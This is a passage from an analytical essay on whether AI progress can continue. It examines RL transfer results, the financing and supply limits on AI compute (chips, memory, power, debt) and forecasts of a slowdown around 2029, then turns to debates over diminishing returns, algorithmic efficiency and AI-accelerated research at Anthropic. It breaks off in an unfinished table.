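The tasks in SWE-Marathon require building complete software systems, far larger than anything in the training tasks. There are only 20 of them, and the model completed five instead of one. Taken together, the improvements are too large to be luck.

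Transfer also occurs between programming languages. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) reports on a model trained to write programs along with proofs that they work. The model's success rate on a set of problems in Verus, a language for writing such programs, rose from 17.2% to 36.6%. In earlier work that Mehta and colleagues summarise, training on long office tasks that involved no programming raised a model's score on SWE-Bench Pro from 20.5% to 26.3%. This gain may come from habits that are useful in both kinds of work, such as keeping track of every requirement.

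All of these tests end in an automatic check. Yin and colleagues ran one of the few controlled experiments on work without one. They trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts each. One copy practised mathematics problems, and a program checked its answers. Another practised open-ended conversation, and its scores came from a reward model, a second model that has learned from people's choices between answers to predict which one they would prefer.

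| Test | Before training | After mathematics with a checker | After conversation with a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |
| Conversation (Arena-Hard) | 26.5 | 64.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics improved conversation, but only 45% as much as training on conversation itself did on AlpacaEval 2, and 71% as much on Arena-Hard. Adding more checkable questions didn't close the gap. A model of the same size, trained on 46 times as many checkable questions drawn from many subjects, scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2 and 65.0 on Arena-Hard.

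In the other direction, the copy that practised conversation did nearly as well on MATH500 as the one that trained on mathematics, even though it never saw a correct answer to a mathematics problem. This supports the view that reinforcement learning, at least in small amounts, mostly brings out what a model has already learned.

The experiment used small models, and conversation is only a rough stand-in for professional work. Another AI model judged the conversations, and an AI judge was far too lenient when grading the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

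Reward models nevertheless offer a way to train on tasks that no program can check. When Yin and colleagues used a reward model to score an equal mix of mathematics and conversation, the model being trained kept its gains in mathematics and reached 54.0 on AlpacaEval 2. To do the same for floor plans or research proposals, a company would have to pay architects or researchers to judge enough examples to train an accurate reward model.

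## How long can spending on chips and power keep growing?

Most substitutes for new human text need a lot of computing, so progress depends heavily on whether companies can keep affording chips and getting data centres built in time. So far they have managed both through rapid sales growth and heavy borrowing. They probably can't keep up the present pace past about 2029 unless AI has greatly enlarged the world economy by then.

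### What the leading companies spend and earn

Companies rarely publish what a training run costs, but we can estimate it roughly from hardware prices. The largest run that Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Nesov estimates in *Slowdown After 2028* that a large training system costs about $45,000 per H100, Nvidia's standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, including the building and networking. An H100 can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training uses about 40% of that, so a run of Grok 4's size would occupy 40,000 H100s for a year. If a chip lasts four years, the run uses up about $450 million of hardware.

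By the same method, a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which Nesov expected to be possible in 2026, costs about $1.7 billion. That run is eight times as large but costs only about four times as much, because Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips do the same arithmetic for less than half the price. Neither figure covers electricity, salaries or the experiments that come before a big run.

The big cloud companies buy most AI hardware. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that their capital spending on AI would reach nearly $700 billion in 2026, still not enough to meet demand for compute. In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the world total at close to $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of world output. The cloud companies' part of that spending had been growing by about 70% a year.

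Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle have paid for most of their spending on chips and power out of their own profits, but those profits can't cover much more. In June, Epoch AI calculated in *The finances of AI* that the five companies' capital spending was on track to overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, any further increase would have to come from savings, lenders or shareholders.

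The companies that develop the leading models mostly rent their compute. Anthropic's third-quarter figures come from the amended filing for its planned stock market listing, as described in MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) and Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). OpenAI has published no such filing, so its figures come from The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* and GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026).

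| July to September 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $16.95 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | nearly 50% | about 47% |
| Operating loss | about $10.9 billion | $567 million |

OpenAI spent more than two dollars for every dollar it earned. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company "remains far off from profitability". Anthropic had made an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before but then swung to a loss, which Rijo attributes to $5 billion of short-term compute. Without that purchase, Anthropic would have made a profit but would have had less to sell.

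Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue figures aren't quite comparable because, when a customer buys through a cloud platform, Anthropic books the full price and OpenAI books only its share (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI’s most important number*). You and Bye estimate that the two companies' combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August.

Growth has slowed in the latest figures. Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic grew 47% in three months, which is slower than before but still very fast for a company of its size. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below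 its own projections. Two flat months are too few to establish a trend. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about as much as it would earn in a year at November's rate.

Anthropic has promised to spend even more. Rijo reports compute commitments of $895.4 billion, or 13 years of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic can meet them only if its sales keep growing fast or the payments are spread over a very long time.

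### Who lends the money

Anthropic also shows how a young company can use far more hardware than it could buy. In November 2025, when its revenue was below $9 billion a year, it announced a $50 billion building programme. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt financing the programme.

Investors committed $34.5 billion to a company created solely to buy more than a gigawatt's worth of TPUs, Google's AI chips, and lease them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the investors, who have a claim on the machines if Anthropic stops paying. Broadcom, which sells the TPU systems, has agreed to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt. Most of the protected debt pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without protection pays 8.5%. Investors in the unprotected debt are also repaid last, so Broadcom's promise explains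 only part of the difference in interest rates.

Five data-centre projects raised another $15.2 billion in much the same way, with Google guaranteeing the rent. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. Lenders arranged much of this debt before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in 2026, so that growth can't be the only reason they lent.

These deals are less reassuring because the guarantees and the collateral depend on the same industry. If demand for AI fell so far that Anthropic missed its payments, second-hand AI chips would also sell for much less, and Broadcom and Google would face claims just as their own sales suffered. Broadcom and its financial partners want to extend the arrangement to more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion to build a one-gigawatt site, this would cost about $760 billion, or fifteen times the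 Anthropic debt.

The Information takes the opposite view, that capital is replacing compute as the main bottleneck. It cites McKinsey's projection that demand for data centres could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030, at a total cost of nearly $7 trillion. The disagreement is partly about dates, since lenders can, in 2026, find $50 billion for one promising company and still be unable to find $7 trillion for the whole industry by 2030.

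### Two growth rates for the same chips

The supply of computing power is still growing quickly, but more slowly than in 2023. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown 2.5-fold a year, according to an October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. It grew about sixfold in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared, when Nvidia's H100 had just come onto the market. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

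In November, however, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year. Both figures can be right because they measure different things. For the October estimate, Epoch AI counts chips in "H100-equivalents" by dividing the number of 8-bit operations a chip can do per second by the number an H100 can do. This measures only arithmetic, and by this measure capacity grew 2.6 times in the same year that agent capacity grew 4.6 times.

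An agent's speed depends at least as much on how fast its chip reads memory as on how fast it does arithmetic. Suppose a model uses 50 billion parameters for each token, each stored in one byte, and runs on a chip that can do 2,000 trillion operations a second and read 4 trillion bytes a second from its memory. Each parameter takes about two operations, so the arithmetic for one token takes 0.05 milliseconds. Reading the parameters takes 12.5 milliseconds, 250 times as long, so the arithmetic units are idle for nearly all of that time.

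Running many agents at once is more efficient because they can share a single reading of the parameters. But each agent also has its own record of the files it has opened and the steps it has taken, which the chip has to store and reread. A new chip with larger, faster memory and faster links to other chips can therefore run many more agents, even if its arithmetic speed has improved less. Over the year, each unit of arithmetic came to support about 1.8 times as much agent work.

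Pretraining keeps the arithmetic units much busier, so 2.5-fold is the better guide to how fast it can grow, and the higher figure is better for estimating how many agents can work at once. Reinforcement learning benefits from both, because the model must generate long attempts before it can learn from them.

### What could run short first

Companies need advanced factories to make the chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading systems had grown 2.5-fold a year, with the number of chips and the performance of each chip both growing about 1.6-fold. Of the two, only the growth in the number of chips eventually requires more factories.

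For now, AI chip designers can take over capacity that used to serve phones and ordinary computers. A reader of Nesov's essay estimated in 2025 that AI used only 5–10% of the most advanced production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of these chips, and that this use was growing 1.65-fold a year. At that rate AI would need all of the 2025 capacity after about five or six years. Another reader expected trouble around 2028. Supply can also jump in the short run. Broadcom's shipments of TPUs rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000, and the computing power of those shipments doubled.

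A finished AI chip also needs advanced packaging, which joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory in a single unit. The first reader thought packaging and memory, not the processors themselves, limited how fast finished chips could be produced.

Memory looks like the tightest limit today. Epoch AI estimates that it makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024. Supply agreements and advance AI orders now take up about half of the available memory capacity, according to a forecast by the market researcher IDC that Android Authority reported in December 2026. If AI's use of memory grew as fast as the computing power of new chips, it would take up the other half within nine months. That can't happen so quickly, because phones and laptops need memory too. AI companies will have to wait for new factories, pay other buyers to give up their share, or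 use less memory for each unit of computing.

Even so, Epoch AI calculates that the memory already on order, due to ship through 2027, could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once on leading models, or billions on efficient open models.

Electricity is also scarce. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the world's AI computing at tens of gigawatts, comparable to the demand of New York state. The largest site in September 2026, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, had an estimated 946 megawatts for its computers. Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, built for Anthropic, has about 1.1 gigawatts of capacity, which presumably includes power for cooling and other equipment.

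The main difficulty with electricity is getting a connection rather than paying for the power. A typical one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion to build but only $0.9 billion a year to operate, so even doubling its power bill would hardly change the total. But a site needs a large link to the grid, permits and the studies that grid operators require, and large American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build. Anthropic's data-centre partner, Fluidstack, got round part of this problem by renting from several developers that already controlled sites with power. The five projects range from 168 to 430 megawatts and can all be built at the same time.

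Building a large data centre usually takes one or two years, but a determined company can sometimes do it much faster. xAI finished the first Colossus in 122 days.

None of these shortages has stopped growth yet. In a report on AI in 2030, commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch AI examined compute, power and data and judged that the industry could probably overcome each bottleneck until then. Shortages could still slow growth, however.

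### The argument from waiting times

Epoch AI has also published an essay, using figures up to mid-2025, that predicts a slowdown soon. It argues that nobody knows what a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, and that it would cost at least a thousand times as much. Investors will therefore prefer to pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, wait for the resulting models to reach customers, and check the returns before paying for more.

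The waits get longer as the sums grow, because each new scale requires companies to build something they could previously rent or buy.

| What a company must do | Investment in compute | Estimated wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
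| Re-equip a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of waiting. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute at the time, and the total was growing about 2.2-fold a year. On that trend, it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but the added delays would push that to about 2035.

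The size of the delay is a rough guess. Elsewhere in the same essay, Epoch AI puts it at eight months and calls four months plausible. Epoch AI also says training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two, because a company can devote a larger share of its chips to training.

The evidence so far goes against the claim about investors. OpenAI plans to spend three times as much on compute in 2026 as it did in 2025, well above the 2.2-fold trend that was expected to slow soon. Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. Lenders did split the money for Anthropic's TPUs into about 16 payments, but these are tied to deliveries less than a month apart. This schedule protects lenders against late deliveries but gives them no time to see what one batch earns before paying for the next.

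Returns also came sooner than the essay assumed. Customers paid for coding agents that ran on existing data centres, so investors had revenue to judge by before the next sites opened.

The claim about construction has proved more accurate. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024. The table compares a few of the record holders, and the planned ones, with that trend.

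| Date | Largest site | H100-equivalents | Seven-month trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Microsoft, Atlanta | 370,000 | 380,000 |
| May 2026 | Meta, Prometheus | 760,000 | 790,000 |
| July 2026 (planned) | SpaceX, Colossus 2 | 1.1 million | 0.9 million |
| October 2027 (planned) | Google, Goodnight | 2.0 million | 3.9 million |
| January 2028 (planned) | Meta, Hyperion | 3.7 million | 5.2 million |

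Colossus 2 did become the largest site, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still described it that way in November. After that, the plans show no new record for 15 months, whereas the longest gap between records since 2024 had been under six. Under these plans, the record would grow about 2.2-fold a year from July 2026 to January 2028, down from 3.3-fold. This is roughly the slowdown we would expect if sites took longer to build.

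However, planned dates can move earlier or later. In its essay, Epoch AI expected Hyperion in late 2029 or 2030, but its June list has the site running at large scale by the start of 2028. A site that nobody had announced by June could still open in late 2027 if its owner built at close to xAI's speed.

### The argument from budgets

Nesov attributes the growth of training systems to higher spending and better value for money, and observes that only the second can go on for decades. His argument doesn't depend on any assumption about patience.

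He bases his figure of 3.55-fold growth a year on three generations of hardware. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 chips that could together do 7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. The leading systems of 2024 had about 100,000 H100s and could do 10²⁰. The site that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026, which can together do about 1.1 × 10²¹. That is a 160-fold increase in four years.

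Each year, a dollar spent on chips bought only about 1.4 times as much computing as the year before. The rest of the growth in computing came from higher spending.

| Year | Cost of a leading training system |
|---|---|
| 2024 | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 | $140 billion |
| 2030 | $770 billion |

Nesov considers the 2028 figure borderline plausible and the 2030 figure out of reach unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Once budgets stop growing, compute would increase only through the 1.4-fold yearly improvement in chips. A tenfold increase would then take nearly seven years, compared with less than two at the earlier pace. This is the 3.7-fold slowdown he describes after about 2027–2029. The compute of AI systems would have grown about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

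Some of Nesov's readers thought he had overstated the slowdown. One expected improvements in chip production and design to sustain 1.56-fold growth a year, which would make the slowdown 2.8-fold. Another pointed out that Nvidia's large profit margins would shrink in a weaker market, cutting the cost of a data centre by 30–60%. Nesov replied that such a price cut would happen only once and, by his calculation, would take less than three years off the 22.

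His forecast of computing capacity for 2026 was good. He expected 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and on Epoch AI's June schedule, the Abilene site was due to reach a million in November. But his cost estimates look much too low. Epoch AI estimates that the New Carlisle site costs about $35 billion for some 700,000 H100-equivalents. That is about $50,000 each, at least twice the $20,000–25,000 that his 2026 figures imply. However, New Carlisle uses Amazon's own chips, so its costs may differ from those of a site with Nvidia chips.

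The plans for 2028 are further from his projection. The system he projected for 2028 would have the computing power of about 15 million H100s, four times what Hyperion is due to have that January. The largest site would have to quadruple its computing power within the year to keep up, unless a company can spread one training run over several sites. Growth in single sites may start to slow somewhat earlier than he expected. But the planned growth of 2.2-fold a year is still much faster than the 1.4-fold he forecast for the years after spending stops growing.

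Continued growth in spending depends on revenue, and leasing has made Nesov's sums look more affordable. At 5.75% interest over five years, the rate and term of most of the Anthropic chip debt, a $140 billion system in 2028 would cost about $33 billion a year, or about half of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate. A $770 billion system in 2030 would cost $180 billion a year, nearly three times that revenue, before electricity or salaries. At those prices, the 2028 system now looks affordable, but the 2030 one would require sales to keep multiplying. If computing costs twice what Nesov assumed, as it did at New Carlisle, even the 2028 system would take nearly all of that revenue.

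Revenue from the leading models is tripling every year and can't keep growing that fast for long. At that rate, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years, according to You and Bye, who don't offer this as a forecast. Either the growth will slow before then or AI will have changed the economy beyond recognition.

In its May 2026 article, Epoch AI estimated a similar date from the supply of chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold, so leading developers have grown partly by taking a larger share. If the two companies' combined share starts at 20% and rises by a third each year, it will reach 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's supply.

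For the total supply of computing power to grow fourfold a year, capital spending would have to roughly triple each year, even with chips becoming 30% more cost-effective annually. Spending of $1 trillion in 2027 would have to rise to more than $9 trillion in 2029, or about 8% of today's world economy. No industry could raise that much so soon unless AI was already making the economy grow much faster.

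### A billion-dollar run, five years on

The arithmetic is easiest to see with a single training run. Suppose one costs $1 billion today and developers want four times as much training compute every year, a little less than the fivefold growth that Epoch AI has measured since 2020. If the cost per FLOP stayed the same, the run would cost 4⁵, or 1,024, times as much after five years. If each dollar buys g times as much computing every year, the cost after n years in billions of dollars is

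**(4/g)ⁿ**

The table uses Epoch AI's figure for improvement in cost-effectiveness (g = 1.3) and Nesov's (g = 1.4).

| Year | Compute | Constant cost per FLOP | 30% better value a year | 40% better value a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 | 4 | $4 billion | $3.1 billion | $2.9 billion |
| 2 | 16 | $16 billion | $9.5 billion | $8.2 billion |
| 3 | 64 | $64 billion | $29 billion | $23 billion |
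| 4 | 256 | $256 billion | $90 billion | $67 billion |
| 5 | 1,024 | $1,024 billion | $276 billion | $190 billion |

Cheaper hardware cuts the final cost by about three-quarters or more, but it delays the rise in cost only briefly. At constant prices, the run would cost more than $50 billion after 2.8 years. If hardware delivered 40% more computing per dollar each year, the run would pass $50 billion after 3.7 years.

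Paying for the machines becomes a problem before paying for the runs does. A run of three and a half months uses only about a fourteenth of a system's four-year life, so the company, or whoever leases to it, must raise about fourteen times the cost of the run. Even in the last column, this comes to about $320 billion in year 3 and $2.6 trillion in year 5. The company can earn money from the machines in the other months, by serving customers or training other models, but somebody has to pay for them first. Longer runs would help a little. If we count from the end of 2026, fourfold growth becomes very hard to finance around 2029 or 2030, close to the dates that Nesov and Epoch AI reach by other methods.

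If spending stopped rising, compute would keep growing for years, though more slowly each year, because the industry would still be adding new chips to the ones it already had. Suppose the world's stock of compute has just tripled in a year, so that two-thirds of it is new. If companies keep spending the same amount, get 30% more compute per dollar each year and retire no chips, the stock grows by 87% in the first year, 60% in the second and 49% in the third. By then there is 4.5 times as much compute as when spending levelled off. A crash in spending would slow growth more sharply, since companies might cancel sites and would eventually have to replace worn-out chips.

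## Does each further improvement cost more than the last?

If compute grows more slowly from about 2029, progress will slow too unless developers get more improvement from each unit of compute. If their methods stayed the same, they would get less, because each further cut in a model's prediction error takes far more compute than the one before. But methods keep improving, and AI now helps improve them.

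### What ten times the compute buys

In their 2020 study, Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as compute rises, but with a very small exponent:

**L ∝ C^(−0.05)**

Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of 11%. The next tenfold increase cuts the remaining loss by another 11%. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute.

Unlike the later Chinchilla formula, this one has no floor, so it treats all of the loss as reducible.

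| Compute | Loss remaining, 2020 formula | Loss above the floor remaining, Chinchilla formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 89% | 66% |
| 100 times | 79% | 44% |
| 1,000 times | 71% | 29% |
| 1,000,000 times | 50% | 9% |

The last column covers only a small part of the total loss, so it looks more encouraging than it should. For a model like Chinchilla, ten times the compute lowers total loss only from 1.97 to 1.92, less than 3%. Under either formula, each further cut of the same percentage takes ten times as much compute as the one before.

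A small drop in loss can still make a model much more capable. Loss is an average over all tokens, and most of them are easy to predict. Suppose one token in a hundred is a decisive step in an argument, and the model gives the right step a probability of 30%. If more training raises that to 82% and changes nothing else, average loss falls by 0.01, about half a percent of Chinchilla's total. But the chance of getting ten such steps right in a row rises from 1 in 170,000 to 1 in 7.

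Those numbers are invented, and the same fall in loss could come from slightly better predictions of where commas go. The scaling law can't distinguish the two cases, so it is weak evidence for both sceptics and enthusiasts.

Loss has also been falling faster lately. OpenAI published the loss of 13 models it has trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

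In *gw's Shortform*, a forum user, gw (2026), gives a less dramatic explanation for the drop in loss. OpenAI, gw says, had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and when it solved the problem around March 2026, it could apply two years of ordinary research and a backlog of unused compute almost at once. If gw is right, much of the drop comes from catching up, and loss won't keep falling at that rate. The published figures track loss by date, not by compute, so they don't show whether the same improvement now takes less compute.

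### Ord's argument about reinforcement learning and reasoning

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, used the million-fold figure in his 2025 essay *The Scaling Paradox* to argue that the returns to pretraining had always been poor. Later that year, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, he argued that the returns to reinforcement learning are even worse.

Ord worked from two graphs that OpenAI released in 2024 with o1, its first reasoning model. Both show scores on AIME, an American mathematics exam for strong school pupils. One plots them against inference compute and the other against the compute used for reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning line rises about half as steeply. Because compute is on a logarithmic scale, a gain in score that takes 10 times as much inference compute would take about 100 times (10 squared) as much reinforcement learning compute.

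| Where the extra compute goes | Increase needed to go from about 20% to 80% on AIME | Increase needed to match 100 times the pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning | 100 times | about 1,000 times |
| Reinforcement learning | 10,000 times | about 1,000,000 times |

GPT-4 used roughly 100 times as much pretraining compute as GPT-3. By Ord's estimate, a comparable improvement from reinforcement learning alone would require a millionfold increase in compute.

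Scaling up reinforcement learning seemed to take little compute at first because developers had been doing so little of it. When it uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase adds only 9% to the compute for the whole training run. Once it uses as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. xAI indicated that it had reached that point with Grok 4 in 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the pace of progress, similarly forecasts that improvement will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute. Ord expects appreciable slowing mainly from 2027.

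Longer reasoning raises the cost of every answer. If a model must reason 100 times as long to raise its score from 20% to 80%, each answer costs about 100 times as much.

### Replies to Ord

Ord's slopes come from one model and one exam in 2024, and reinforcement learning has improved since. The Surge AI training run described earlier brought large gains with at most 3.6 billion tokens of attempts, while a typical pretraining run uses trillions. A developer who starts with better tasks, better scoring and a stronger model can get more from the same compute than the o1 graph implies. Returns may still diminish within any one method, as Ord claims, but his million-fold figure is a poor guide to what the next model will cost.

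Longer reasoning may also help models more than it could in 2024. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) writes that early reasoning models such as o1 probably stopped improving once they reasoned for longer than they had in training. If a model's longest training attempt had 100,000 tokens, letting it use a million would not have helped. Some newer models keep improving well past their training lengths, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation.

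Compute extrapolation lets a company train on fairly short attempts and save the enormous ones for the few problems that justify them, as Anthropic did with Fermat's Last Theorem. Extra compute may still bring smaller gains once attempts run longer than those in training. Tillman measures this with a slope, where 0.5 means the additional gain is half what the earlier trend would predict. He thinks developers began to master the technique only in the past year, and perhaps only in some fields. It should work best in fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity, where a model can easily recognise partial progress, so it may do little for graphic design.

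Companies that buy the compute can reply that stronger models attract more customers, whose payments fund the next round of compute. They can afford rising costs as long as the value of the work rises too. Wages suggest that it doesn't rise fast enough, because an agent that can do a two-hour task instead of a one-hour task saves twice the wages, which doesn't justify ten times the compute. But an improvement can be worth much more if it lets an employer stop checking the work. Ord's argument is therefore strongest for small gains on jobs that people will keep reviewing anyway.

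### Small models that beat large ones

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist and former head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, argues in *On the slow death of scaling* that making models bigger has become an unreliable way to improve them. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* summarises her evidence. Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters. Hooker finds the same trend across two years of entries to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. She adds that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining loss, and that results on actual tasks are "murky or inconsistent".

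Comparing parameter counts exaggerates the saving in training compute, because developers often train small models on more data than is compute-optimal. Falcon 180B was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Falcon and 7 × 10²³ for Llama. Falcon therefore used about five times as much compute, although it had more than 22 times as many parameters.

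Still, the comparison supports Hooker's case that performance depends on more than compute. Falcon was trained on about 19 tokens per parameter, close to Chinchilla's ratio, while Llama was trained on nearly 1,900, which is an inefficient use of compute. Llama, released less than eight months later, still outperformed Falcon, so Meta must have had much better data or methods. Some small models on a public leaderboard may also have scored higher because they were trained for its tests.

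But Hooker's examples compare new small models with old large ones. Meta used similar methods to train the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3, and the 70B version was clearly better, so a company that wants the best possible model still has a reason to make it large. The examples are better evidence that methods have improved than that making models larger no longer helps.

The 2025 paper *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* uses the scaling law to argue that diminishing returns will eventually let developers with modest budgets nearly catch up with the leaders. It was written by Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson, who directs the FutureTech research group at MIT. The Chinchilla formula shows how this catching up can happen. Suppose the leader always has ten times as much compute as its rival. When the rival has as much compute as was used to train Chinchilla, the leader's loss is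 0.053 lower. When both have ten times more, the gap is 0.035, and after another tenfold increase it is 0.023.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson give reasons to think that these shrinking gaps in loss mean shrinking gaps in capability. This is the weakest step in their argument, because small differences in loss can matter a lot on long tasks. If they are right, that is bad for investors who are paying for a lasting lead, but buyers could get nearly the best performance from a cheaper model.

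### How fast methods improve

Researchers measure progress in training methods by how much less compute a developer needs to reach the same performance. The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI. They gathered more than 200 results from models released between 2012 and 2023 and fitted a scaling law in which a unit of compute achieves more each year. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Efficiency therefore grew about 2.8-fold a year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold.

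Leading companies don't publish equivalent figures for their current models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, mentions rumours of tenfold gains a year and guesses how a company would calculate them. In Davidson's invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Using the scaling law for its 2025 methods, the company calculates that those methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the new methods are about 3.3 times as efficient.

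The result can depend on the size of the training run, because some methods help large models much more than small ones. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a sparse design is only 1.1 times as efficient as a dense one at 10²⁰ FLOP but 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. If compute grows from the first level to the second after the sparse design is invented, the design will appear to have brought a fourfold gain, although without that growth the gain would have been only 10%.

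*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Thompson and colleagues, 2025) starts from an estimate that training efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. When the researchers removed important innovations one at a time from small models, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations in the literature added less than another tenfold. Most of the remaining gain came from the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows with compute, so it is far larger in a recent large model than in a small one.

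This weakens a common reply to the sceptics, that better methods will keep progress going when compute runs short. If past gains in efficiency depended on growing compute, a slowdown in compute would slow those gains too. Davidson accepts the point but thinks the distortion in companies' own figures is small, because they probably compare models released only months apart. In his example, the company can correct for scale by training with the 2026 methods on only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the result, the gain is 2.5-fold instead of 3.3-fold. His correction is convincing for yearly comparisons, but companies would have to publish real figures to show how large it is.

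### The falling price of a given performance

Better methods also make models cheaper to use. Stanford HAI's AI Index for 2025 tracked the price of matching GPT-3.5's score of 64.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The price fell more than 280-fold, from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents by October 2024 with Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, a small Google model.

In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Thompson and colleagues found that the price of achieving a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming had been falling five- to tenfold a year. Cheaper hardware and competition explain part of that. After allowing for both, they attributed about a threefold yearly gain to better algorithms.

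At these rates, an answer that takes 100 times the usual amount of reasoning would cost as much in two to three years as an ordinary answer does now. So Ord can be right that each gain is very expensive when a model first achieves it, even though buyers who wait get it cheaply. For unsupervised use, the delay may matter more than the initial price, since an office needs work that meets a fixed standard rather than the best model available.

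For a buyer, the cost of a correctly finished task is a better measure than the price per token. If the price per token falls tenfold but a newer model writes ten times as many tokens before answering, the bill stays the same.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Efficiency gains come from researchers, and the leading companies now have AI agents doing some of the research. If the agents greatly speed up the researchers' work, efficiency could rise faster just as growth in compute slows.

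METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on staffing, training compute and the performance of unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. The evaluators would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

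The public part of the case depends mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The result changes with the models and methods of analysis.

| Comparison | Recent pace, relative to the earlier one |
|---|---|
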